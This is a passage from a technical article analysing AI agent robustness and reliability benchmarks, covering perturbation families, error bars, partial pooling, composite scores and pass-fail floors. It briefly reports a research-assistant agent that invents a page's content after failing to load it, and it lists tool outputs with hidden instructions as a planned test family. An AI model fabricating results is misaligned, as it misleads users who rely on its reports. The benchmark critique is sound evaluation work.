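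The scoring also rewards retries that would be useless. After an error message that the user's credentials are invalid or expired, the agent gets full credit for making the correct call again. That error and the rate limit, which immediate retries can make worse, account for 46 of the 106 extra correct answers. The standard test also includes only one error per task. When Zhou and colleagues let the timeout recur up to three times, ToolRL-Clean's accuracy fell from 47.7 to 14.6 per cent.

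### The held-out-family test

Training on every published family can raise the scores in every column, so a breakdown alone can't distinguish general improvement from practice on those families. Testing on new tasks isn't enough, because they may contain the same kinds of perturbation. The most direct evidence comes from leaving a whole family out of training and testing on it, much as Yin and colleagues did with single image corruptions.

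The transition results serve this purpose, but nobody knows how much the model would have gained from training on transition errors. Zhou and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with the reward group. They trained one model on observation and action perturbations and another on observation, action and reward perturbations, using the same number of training examples and steps for both.

| Training | Accuracy on reward perturbations | Drop from clean score |
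|---|---|---|
| Clean examples (ToolRL-Clean) | 18.8% | 45.0 points |
| Observation and action | 23.0% | 38.8 points |
| Observation, action and reward | 30.3% | 34.5 points |

Accuracy rose by 11.5 points in total. Training without reward perturbations accounted for 4.2 points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 6.8), a little over a third of the gain, and adding them to the training accounted for the other 7.3. Some of the improvement was therefore general, but treating all 11.5 points as general robustness would greatly overstate it.

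The split looks different when measured by the drops, which shrink by 10.5 points in total. Well over half of that, 6.2 points, comes without training on the group. But about 2 of those points reflect a lower clean score, so raw accuracy is the safer measure of transfer here.

The interval covers chance variation among the 696 test samples but not between training runs, so a second run might give a different result. ToolRL-Clean is an imperfect baseline because it was trained on about 4,000 clean examples, while the other two models were each trained on 1,881 distinct examples, repeated to fill the training set. Comparing those two models with each other avoids that problem.

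### Practice and transfer in other studies

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed version of this experiment. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on map searches and calculations in a simulated environment, then added three kinds of perturbed example, separately and together. The table's three middle columns show the change in accuracy from undisturbed conditions, in percentage points. The last column shows how often the model refused when a tool had failed and no alternative existed.

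| Added to the training data | Misleading tool | Redirection to another tool | Reversed order of tools | Correct refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected tool feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Unrecoverable errors | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Renamed and reworded tools | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

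Most of the improvement was on the kinds of disturbance that the training data covered. Training on unexpected feedback nearly removed the loss from redirections, and training on unrecoverable errors raised correct refusals from almost none to almost all. But training with renamed tools also improved results by 17 points when the tools had to be used in reverse order, a change unlike anything in that training.

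The refusal column shows that a model that learned to recover from unexpected feedback still refused only 1.7 per cent of impossible tasks. An agent can therefore get better at continuing after an error without learning when to stop. AgentRobustBench's transition score would reflect only the improvement, because it gives no credit for stopping.

Training gains transfer less when the setting changes more. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents in one of five simulated environments, including an online shop and a household, and tested them in all five. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the training environment, but the average change in the other four ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7.

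Xi and colleagues also report an overall average, which combines results from the training environment with results from the others. A 3-billion-parameter agent trained in the household gained 19.7 points overall, but four-fifths of that gain came from the household itself. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained in a grid world gained 1.8 points overall, while its score in the online shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Transfer is probably harder here than in AgentRobustBench, because these environments are entirely different settings rather than perturbations of one task. But the average misleads in the same way, because the size of the gain depends on how many of the averaged components the agent trained on.

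Tests on unseen questions can miss the problem. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning for language models more generally, found that models trained on a benchmark's training questions scored almost as well as models trained directly on its test questions. Further tests that changed the difficulty or type of question still exposed weaknesses.

Some developers state that they trained for a benchmark. *GenesisFunc* (2026) describes a model whose training data use tools taken directly from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calls. It labels the BFCL results "in-domain" and reports two other benchmarks separately. AgentRobustBench takes 32 of its 199 clean tasks from BFCL, so a model trained on BFCL's tools might have an advantage on those tasks before any perturbation, and keeping a perturbation family out of training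 would not remove that advantage.

Benchmarks for programming agents have a related problem, because models may have memorised the answers. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, because of concerns about contamination. Anthropic screens such benchmarks for problems that show signs of memorisation and excludes those from its headline figures. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests for memorisation by revealing a fault's description piece by piece and checking whether the model supplies details it has not yet been given. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of 731 tasks in an earlier benchmark and tightened the grading, but acknowledges that its protocol cannot prevent memorisation during training.

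The studies show that training on a robustness benchmark can raise a score far more than it improves behaviour elsewhere, as happened earlier with ImageNet-C, so a developer who wanted a higher rank could easily get one. They don't show that developers are deliberately doing this. Zhou and colleagues disclosed what they did and tested for transfer.

### Running the test on a public leaderboard

Researchers who control the training can leave out one family at a time. Zhou and colleagues did this for the reward group and, less completely, for transition errors, but not for observation or action perturbations. Computing time is a small obstacle at this scale, since each of their main training runs took about nine hours on two workstation graphics processors.

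A held-out family that closely resembles the training data would overstate transfer, and the resemblance is not always obvious. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training on Sokoban, a simple grid puzzle, prepared agents better for a science environment than training in a more realistic household environment did. Holding out several families in turn makes the result depend less on any one choice.

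The organiser of a leaderboard has less control. Contributors to AgentRobustBench run their own models and upload only the answers, and the organiser cannot tell from these how the models were trained. The leaderboard shows accuracy for all four groups beside the headline score, but Zhou and colleagues have published the perturbed data and the training recipe, so contributors can train on all 22 types.

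An organiser could instead add a family that developers have not seen. Zhou and colleagues list eight further kinds of failure for future versions, including tools that report success without doing anything and tool outputs that contain hidden instructions. A new family would be most informative the first time the organiser used it, before contributors could train on it.

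## AgentPerturb: when a breakdown is too noisy to read

Adding perturbation families makes a benchmark harder to train for, but every family needs its own test runs. *AgentPerturb*, an October 2026 study by researchers at Tencent and three universities, splits its results into 12 families with 25 tasks in each. Results differ widely between families and between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. But with so few tasks per family, chance alone can produce differences of similar size.

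### Four inputs and three kinds of error

The study disturbs four of an agent's inputs: the user's request, the written procedure for the task, the context carried over from earlier conversation, and the description of the tools. It disturbs each by removing needed information, adding irrelevant information or introducing an error. In a coding task, the request might no longer say how long to store data, the procedure might tell the agent to merge its changes before testing them, or the tool list might contain duplicate names for one operation. Combining the four inputs with the three types of change gives 12 perturbation families.

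One language model writes the altered tasks, and another checks that they are still solvable. If the missing information is necessary, the agent can ask a simulated user, who will supply it.

The tasks come from two environments. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, collected long assignments written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), or Toolathlon, covers 32 software applications with 604 tools. Each of ten models attempts 25 tasks per environment, once undisturbed and once in each family, which makes 300 perturbed episodes per model and environment. (An episode is one complete attempt at a task.)

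Neither set of 25 tasks is clearly representative. *AgentPerturb* describes its APEX-Agents tasks as the whole benchmark, but Vidgen and colleagues published 480. The Toolathlon tasks are the ones for which every run finished within the computing budget.

### What the averages hide

The table shows each model's score out of 100 and the percentage of its clean score that it lost under perturbation. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, while Toolathlon counts only complete successes.

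| Model | APEX clean | APEX perturbed | APEX loss | Toolathlon clean | Toolathlon perturbed | Toolathlon loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
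| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Average | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

The average losses are similar in the two environments, but individual models' losses vary widely. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max have the same clean score of 64.0 on APEX-Agents, yet they lose 15.5 and 43.1 per cent respectively. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash loses ten times as large a share of its score as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but on Toolathlon it loses a slightly smaller share. The rank correlation between losses in the two environments is only about 0.05, so a model's rank in one is almost no help in predicting its rank in the other.

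Some of that disagreement is probably noise. GLM-5.2 ranks as the least robust model on Toolathlon, but its perturbed score, 7.1, is the same as Qwen3.8-Max's. Its loss is larger only because it solved four clean tasks and Qwen3.8-Max solved three. If it had solved one fewer clean task, its loss would have been 41 per cent instead of 56.

The breakdown by family covers only the five models with family scores in both environments: the two DeepSeek models, the two Kimi models and Qwen3.8-Max. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request causes a far larger average loss than any other combination. On APEX-Agents, the loss is more spread out, and errors in the procedure cause only slightly more than several other combinations.

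Averaging the grid by row and column can obscure this. Suppose the score drops 24 points in the dominant cell and 6 in each of the other 11. The average drop is then 12 points for the user's request, 10.5 for missing information, and 6 for every other row and column. A reader would see two weaknesses where there is one, and a reader given only the overall average of 7.5 would see no serious weakness.

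The contrast between the environments may partly reflect differences in scoring. The five models solved only about 26 per cent of the clean Toolathlon tasks, so no cell could show a drop of more than 26 points there, while on APEX-Agents they could also lose partial credit. Even so, an operator whose agent does one kind of work has little reason to rely on a breakdown measured on another kind.

Success rates also leave out how many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) an agent uses. For Hunyuan-3-High, the mean number of tokens per successful episode rose by 73 per cent under perturbation, and successes per million tokens fell by 44 per cent. A few very long episodes caused the increase, so the median number of tokens per success hardly changed. The median better describes a typical run, but the mean matters to anyone paying for the tokens.

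A success rate also doesn't measure whether the agent noticed the disturbance. The researchers read all 30 episodes in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the clean task but failed a perturbed version. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. Only ten of the 30 episodes came from APEX-Agents, where the agent's score fell by 41 points, so most of that fall presumably came from lost partial credit.

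### What 25 tasks can show

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error beside every score. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ independent tasks it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. At a success rate of 50 per cent on 25 tasks, the standard error is 10 points and the interval runs from about 30 to 70 per cent. *Pooling*, or combining the episodes from several families into one estimate, would shrink the margin from about 20 points to under 6 if all 300 episodes were independent.

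The usual interval also works badly on small samples. For an agent that succeeds on 2 of 25 tasks, it runs from −3 to 19 per cent, and for one that succeeds on none, it has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova found in simulations that such intervals are usually too narrow (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025). They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which gives 2 to 25 per cent for the first agent and 0 to 13 per cent for the second. *AgentPerturb* reports no intervals for its scores or its 12 cells. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small.

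Finer breakdowns are even less reliable. *AgentPerturb* divides Hunyuan-3-High's tool perturbations into four kinds of edit and reports that a false tool description lowers success by 21.1 points, about four times as much as removing a tool. Each figure comes from only 19 pairs of episodes, so the false description caused a net loss of four successes and the removed tool a net loss of one. Even if no task changed from failure to success, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The proposed explanation, that a false description triggers no error message to warn the agent, is plausible, but these numbers can't confirm it. The researchers call the comparison descriptive.

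### Three hundred episodes on 25 tasks

Pooling all 12 cells gives 300 episodes, but they are not independent. An agent that can't do a task undisturbed will usually fail all 12 altered versions too. Statisticians measure this similarity with the *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, which is 0 if results on the same task are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are always identical. With $m$ episodes per task, the variance of the average grows by the *design effect*:

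$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of episodes by $D$ gives the number of independent episodes that they are worth.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this formula on real evaluation results. In one test, a small model answered 100 maths problems generated from templates. When the problems came from 100 templates, its score varied between samples with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2. (Part of the gap arises because 100 templates are a large share of those available.)

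The table uses several values of $\rho$ for 25 tasks with 12 episodes each. Miller does not report $\rho$ for translated questions, but it can be calculated from his standard errors.

| $\rho$ | Where it was measured | Independent episodes that 300 are worth | 95% margin at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no similarity) | 300 | ±6 points |
| 0.04 | Coding tasks from the same repository | about 210 | ±7 |
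| 0.28 | One maths question in ten languages | about 74 | ±11 |
| 0.74 | Variants of one maths template | about 33 | ±17 |
| 1 | (identical results) | 25 | ±20 |

AgentPerturb seems to be near the bottom of this table. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 7 of the 25 clean Toolathlon tasks, and those seven have 84 perturbed versions. According to the audit of its failures, it failed 20 of these versions, so it solved 64. Its published score of 21.4 per cent also corresponds to about 64 successes in 300 episodes, so it must have solved almost none of the 216 versions of the other 18 tasks. $\rho$ is therefore at least 0.7, which makes the standard error of its perturbed score about 7 points, compared with 2.4 if all the episodes were independent.

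These margins apply to anyone who wants to know how an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. That includes most buyers, since few will use an agent for exactly these 25 tasks. For someone interested only in these 25, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, so the margins would reflect only the variation between repeated runs.

Using more tasks would help most. With the same 300 episodes, a tester could give 100 tasks three perturbations each instead of giving 25 tasks all 12. If $\rho$ were 0.7, those episodes would carry as much information as 125 independent ones instead of 34. Each family would still have 25 tasks, but comparisons between families would be less exact because the families would no longer share tasks.

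### How pairing helps

Using the same tasks throughout has a benefit when the question is how much success an agent loses. Miller gives the standard error of a difference between two scores on the same tasks, where $r$ is the correlation between the task results:

$$SE_{drop} = \sqrt{SE_{clean}^2 + SE_{pert}^2 - 2r\,SE_{clean}\,SE_{pert}}$$

Tasks that are hard without a perturbation are usually hard with one too, so the correlation $r$ between clean and perturbed results is usually positive, which reduces the standard error of the drop. Suppose an agent solves 16 of 25 tasks in clean conditions and 11 of the same 25 under perturbation. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a drop of 20 percentage points with a standard error of 14. If six tasks changed from success to failure and one changed from failure to success, the paired standard error is 10.

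Pairing makes a much bigger difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Toolathlon. Its overall drop of 6.6 points has a standard error of about 11 points if the clean and perturbed scores are treated as separate samples, but between 2 and 5 points if they are paired, depending on how the 20 failures were spread over the seven tasks.

Pairing can also make comparisons between models more precise. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max differ by 18 points on perturbed APEX-Agents tasks. If all 12 versions of a task tended to succeed or fail together, treating the two models' scores as separate samples could give that gap a standard error as high as 14 points. Pairing their results task by task would probably give a smaller error.

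Pairing does not remove the variation between repeated runs. AgentPerturb runs each clean task once and compares that run with all 12 perturbed ones, so if the agent succeeds on the clean run by luck, that success can count as a loss in all 12 comparisons. A second clean run of each task would add only 25 episodes to the existing 325 and improve every comparison. It would also show how large a "drop" appears when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind, comparing two samples from the same model.

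### The worst of twelve cells

The worst cell of a breakdown exaggerates bad luck, as a composite based on the minimum does, and with 12 cells the effect is large. Suppose every perturbation family lowers an agent's true score by 8 points, and each measured drop has a standard error of 10, with independent errors. The largest of the 12 measured drops will average about 24 points, three times the true value. If the cells share half of their error variance because they use the same tasks and clean run, the largest will still average about 20.

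Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same problem in comparisons of a model's accuracy between social groups. In their simulations, the gap between the best and worst groups came out too large on average, and dividing the same number of people into more groups made the exaggeration worse. They correct for this by subtracting the expected noise from the observed variance between groups:

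$$\hat{\tau}^2 = \max\left(0,\ s^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} SE_k^2\right)$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the measured results, $K$ is the number of groups and $\hat{\tau}$ is the estimated true spread. If the 12 drops have a standard deviation of 12.8 points and each has a standard error of 10, the estimated true spread is the square root of 164 − 100, or 8 points. The formula assumes independent errors. Error that all the cells share moves them together without spreading them out, so a tester should subtract only the error specific to each cell.

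Averaging five models makes the cells in AgentPerturb steadier than those of a single model, but all five attempted the same 25 tasks, so the results still depend on which tasks were chosen. On APEX-Agents, the worst cell is so close to the next that another set of tasks might well change which one is worst. The worst cell on Toolathlon is more believable because the margin is wide and the reason is obvious, since an agent that has lost part of the request may have to stop and ask the user.

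### Partial pooling

A composite score pools all families completely, and a breakdown does not pool them at all. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that moves each family's result towards the overall mean, and moves noisy results further. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use a version that moves each result towards a prediction from related groups. With the overall mean $\bar{d}$ in place of that prediction, the estimate for a family with a measured drop of $d_f$ is

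$$\hat{d}_f = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE_f^2}\,d_f + \frac{SE_f^2}{\tau^2 + SE_f^2}\,\bar{d}$$

Suppose one cell has a measured drop of 30 points with a standard error of 10, the mean drop is 8, and the true spread between families is also 8. The measured drop gets a weight of 64/164, or 0.39, and the mean gets 0.61, so the estimate is 0.39 × 30 + 0.61 × 8, or about 17 points. If more tasks reduced the standard error to 5 and the measured drop stayed at 30, the estimate would rise to about 24.

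When every family has the same standard error, partial pooling leaves their order unchanged. An engineer can learn from it that the worst family is probably less bad than it looks, but that family is still the first one to investigate.

Fogliato and colleagues tested their method on four language models, using small samples of questions grouped mostly by topic or task, and compared the estimates with results on the full datasets. On average, the squared error was about 30 per cent lower than that of the plain group averages, with the largest gains in small groups. Perturbation families may behave differently from topics, but having few observations per group poses the same problem. Medical researchers use similar methods to check whether a treatment works equally well in 10 to 30 subgroups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect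 estimation* (2026) cites evidence from repeated clinical trials that these methods can predict results better than standard estimates.

Instead of the overall mean, a tester could use the mean for perturbations of the same input, such as all three that disturb the user's request. *AgentPerturb* offers some support for this. Families that disturb the same input tend to harm the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.39 for families that share neither input nor type of error. But the 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from 0.00 to 0.13. Families that share only a type of error have an average correlation of 0.37, so there is no similar case for grouping by type.

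Partial pooling works best when true drops cluster around the mean. It does worst when one family really is unlike the rest, because the formula can't distinguish a real exception from a lucky or unlucky result. If missing information in the request truly lowered an agent's score by 30 points, a pooled estimate of 17 would hide much of the problem. A benchmark can report both the measured and the pooled figures, and testers can repeat an extreme family on new tasks to get an estimate free of the selection effect. They would need even more runs to show that an agent stays above a floor in that family.

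## Two reliability profiles: one with an overall score and one without

Two groups have recently proposed standard ways to report an agent's reliability, but they disagree about whether to combine the results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by researchers at Princeton University, averages most of its metrics into one overall score and also reports the parts. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, recommend many of the same metrics but refuse to combine them. They set minimum requirements, called floors, and an agent that fails any of them gets no profile, however good its average. The paper is a working draft for MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks.

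### How the Princeton score is built

The Princeton researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions require web searches, calculations and reading files, and the researchers used the 165 questions in its validation set. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks that have verified answer keys.

The overall score covers three dimensions. *Consistency* measures how similar repeated runs of a task are in outcome, steps and cost. *Predictability* measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its successes and failures. *Robustness* is the mean of three ratios:

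$$R_{fault} = \min\left(\frac{Acc_{fault}}{Acc_0},\ 1\right) \qquad R_{env} = \min\left(\frac{Acc_{pert}}{Acc_0},\ 1\right) \qquad R_{prompt} = \min\left(\frac{Acc_{para}}{Acc_0},\ 1\right)$$

Each ratio compares accuracy under one kind of perturbation with accuracy in undisturbed runs, $Acc_0$. For $R_{fault}$, tool calls time out or return errors. For $R_{env}$, the tools use different parameter names or return dates and times in a different format. For $R_{prompt}$, the agent receives five paraphrases of each task, written in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations.

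The cap at 1 makes even a harmless perturbation look slightly damaging on average. If the measured ratio has a standard error of 0.05, the capped ratio will average about 0.98.

The overall score is the mean of the three dimensions:

$$R = \frac{1}{3}\left(R_{Con} + R_{Pred} + R_{Rob}\right), \qquad R_{Rob} = \frac{1}{3}\left(R_{fault} + R_{env} + R_{prompt}\right)$$

Each ratio makes up a third of a third of the overall score, so its nominal weight is one ninth. If an agent's fault ratio fell from 1.0 to 0.4, its overall score would fall by 0.6/9, or 0.067. An agent that normally completes 75 per cent of its tasks would then complete only 30 per cent when its tools malfunctioned.

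How serious that fall looks depends on whether the reader compares scores or ranks. The table shows six of the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard.

| Rank | Accuracy | Overall | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
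| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 14 | 27.9% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

If the top agent's fault ratio fell by 0.6, its overall score would drop to 0.80, about the same as the seventh-place agent's. A buyer comparing ranks would notice the drop, but one who saw only the score would have no reason to suspect that the agent fails most of its tasks when tools go wrong.

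### Which parts decide the ranking

The Princeton researchers report that fault and environment robustness are close to the maximum for most models, while prompt robustness varies widely. The first two should therefore have small effective weights, which readers can check using the dashboard and the covariance formula from the first section.

| Ratio | Nominal weight in robustness | Effective weight, all 15 agents | Effective weight, 12 agents |
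|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 33% | 35% | 6% |
| Environment | 33% | 26% | 26% |
| Prompt | 33% | 39% | 68% |

The last column leaves out three agents with fault ratios of 0.81, 0.88 and 0.92. Among the other 12, all with fault ratios of at least 0.95, prompt robustness accounts for about two thirds of the differences in the robustness score, as the researchers' description suggests. With all 15 agents, the three ratios have fairly similar effective weights, because the three agents with low fault ratios account for most of the variation in fault robustness. A buyer choosing among agents that handle faults well is therefore comparing scores that differ mainly because of paraphrases, even though the formula still gives paraphrases a weight of only a third.

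Scores may be so high partly because of how the researchers inject faults. Their program selects 20 per cent of tool calls for a fault. In the published pseudocode, it then retries each selected call up to three times, with a 30, then 50, then 70 per cent chance of success. All three attempts fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.105, so only about 2 per cent of all calls return an error to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls per task would see no errors in about four tasks out of five. The paper's description instead has the agent making the retries, which would make the test harder. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, a fault ratio near 1 is weak evidence of how well agents cope with unreliable tools.

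Robustness as a whole has little influence on the overall ranking:

| Component | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 33% | 16% |
| Predictability | 33% | 71% |
| Robustness | 33% | 13% |
| of which fault | 11% | 3% |
| of which environment | 11% | 6% |
| of which prompt | 11% | 4% |

Predictability affects the overall score most because it varies most, from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency ranges only from 0.69 to 0.84 and robustness from 0.84 to 0.99. Without predictability, the agent in 14th place would move up to joint eighth.

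The predictability measure is also closely tied to accuracy. It is based on the *Brier score*, which averages the squared gap between an agent's stated confidence $c_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$R_{Pred} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose an agent always says it is 90 per cent confident. It scores 0.99 for each success and 0.19 for each failure, so its predictability is 0.19 plus 0.80 times its accuracy. That is 0.33 at 17 per cent accuracy and 0.83 at 80 per cent. Overconfident agents therefore look more predictable simply by getting more tasks right. Across the dashboard's 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of 0.93 with predictability and 0.92 with the overall score. The researchers intended their metrics to be independent of raw accuracy, but the overall score is far from independent of it. Still, an agent that is often wrong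 while claiming to be sure really is less reliable, so the correlation is not simply an error.

Averaging also affects the paper's main finding, that reliability has improved only slightly over 24 months of rising accuracy. The improvement looks small partly because a third of the score comes from robustness, which is already close to its maximum for most models. Between the last agent on the dashboard and the first, predictability nearly doubles, but the overall score rises by only a quarter. The researchers also report the separate trends, which are more informative. Calibration, the match between average confidence and average success, has improved noticeably, while outcomes still vary a lot between runs of the same task.

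### Why safety is left out

The Princeton researchers also measure *safety*, meaning whether agents break rules and how much harm this does. They leave it out of the overall score because serious violations are rare and averaging safety with other results would hide them. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1 per cent. They propose treating safety as a hard constraint instead, but do not set a threshold.

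They give other reasons elsewhere. According to Princeton's *Methodology*, a page on the dashboard, safety is about broken rules, which differ in kind from task performance. In *New Paper*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they say they are still working out how to measure safety. These are reasons for caution about one metric, but the argument about rare harm applies more widely.

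It applies to some faults as well. In the Princeton test, truncated, malformed and empty responses together make up 10 per cent of the injected faults. If the program retries calls as in the pseudocode and an agent makes ten calls per task, these responses reach it in about 2 per cent of tasks. An agent that failed all of those tasks, and no others, would lose about 0.02 on its fault ratio and 0.002 on its overall score. Some of those failures might be harmful. The paper describes a research assistant that invents the content of a page it could not load. The fault ratio counts that the same as stopping with an honest error message.

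So the researchers' reason for excluding safety is also a reason to report damaging failures after faults separately. It does not justify removing fault robustness from the average, because the ratio mostly measures ordinary failures that occur at an ordinary rate.

Reporting safety separately is not enough to reveal rare harm either, because the safety score is itself an average:

$$R_{Saf} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

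Severity is 0.25 for a low-level violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. The agent in the researchers' example commits a high-level violation in 1 per cent of its tasks, so it scores 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. An agent that commits a low-level violation in 4 per cent of its tasks also scores 0.99. Readers can tell the two apart only by looking at frequency and severity separately, and the dashboard lists both.

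### What the dashboard adds

The dashboard ranks the agents by overall score and shows every component score in the same row, so readers can see that no agent is best at everything. The top-ranked agent leads on predictability, the second on consistency, the third on safety and the seventh on robustness.

The seventh agent keeps nearly all of its accuracy under perturbation, but its accuracy without perturbation is only 50.3 per cent. The accuracy column lets readers calculate that, with paraphrased instructions, this agent would complete about 48 per cent of its tasks, while the third agent, with a lower prompt ratio of 0.90, would complete about 72 per cent.

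Publishing the formula for each part also helped expose a mistake. Four readers independently noticed that the original measure of outcome consistency gave zero to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded in four runs out of five scored the same as one that succeeded in two or three. In the corrected formula, a task with success rate $\hat{p}$ scores $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, so four successes out of five give 0.36 and two or three give 0.04. The researchers also closed several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers during the test, such as visiting websites that host copies.

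### A profile built on floors

Hsu and colleagues define reliability differently, as assurance that an agent will stay within intended limits. They assess a particular bank's installation of an agent rather than a model. Their *Agent Reliability Profile* states how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. A bank can then test whether the agent works reliably under those conditions.

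In one of their examples, a coding agent may read code, run tests and propose changes, but a person must approve any merge into the main code. The profile has three floors:

- The agent attempts no catastrophic action during the test.
- It recognises when a request is outside its assigned work often enough to meet a mandatory threshold.
- It never leaves its tools in a state from which they can't recover.

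Falling below any floor blocks the profile, even if average performance is high. Hsu and colleagues want banks to set the floors before testing so that banks cannot choose thresholds the agent has already met. The reported results should include success across repeated runs, robustness to controlled perturbations, attempts at prohibited actions, and the frequency and severity of errors. Hsu and colleagues credit the Princeton paper with outlining these measures but keep the results separate.

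The profile's one summary figure describes the evidence, not the agent's performance. A bank can assert a claim from its own documents (Level 1), test it (Level 2) or have an independent assessor test it (Level 3). Each of the profile's four parts has its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four. If an assessor has verified three parts and the bank has only asserted the fourth, the headline is Level 1, whereas a mean of 2.5 would hide the untested part.

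In MLCommons's earlier Agentic Product Maturity Ladder (2025), a system moves up by meeting reliability thresholds for principles, such as staying within set boundaries, in a fixed order. Buyers can easily compare systems by level, but the order acts as a strict weighting because strength on a later principle can't make up for failing an earlier one. Two systems at the same level may also have very different results on later principles.

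### The statistical cost of floors

Each added floor gives a sound agent another chance to fail by bad luck. Suppose a profile has ten floors and a sound agent passes each with probability 0.95. If the results are independent, it passes all ten with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. To pass all ten with probability 0.95, it would need a probability of about 0.995 on each. The problem is smaller if agents or test runs tend to pass or fail several floors together.

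Allowing retests reduces these false rejections but lets weak agents pass. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of passing each attempt has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A profile therefore needs to state the final result and how many times the bank ran the test.

Testing whether an agent meets a floor for rare failures also takes many runs. An agent that fails in 1 per cent of runs has a probability of $0.99^n$ of completing $n$ independent runs without a failure. This falls below 5 per cent at $n = 299$, so a tester needs about 300 clean runs to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. For a rate below 0.1 per cent, the number is about 3,000. Five runs of each of the 26 τ-bench tasks make 130 runs. If these were independent and had no violations, the agent's true violation rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent at the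 same confidence level. Repeated runs of the same few tasks give less information than independent runs, as AgentPerturb's small cells showed.

Good agents often fail such a test too. The table compares two rules that give a tester the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 299 runs | Chance of at most one failure in 473 runs |
|---|---|---|
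| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

An agent that fails half as often as permitted would fail the first test more than three times out of four. More runs make it easier to recognise a good agent, as long as the tester allows a few failures.

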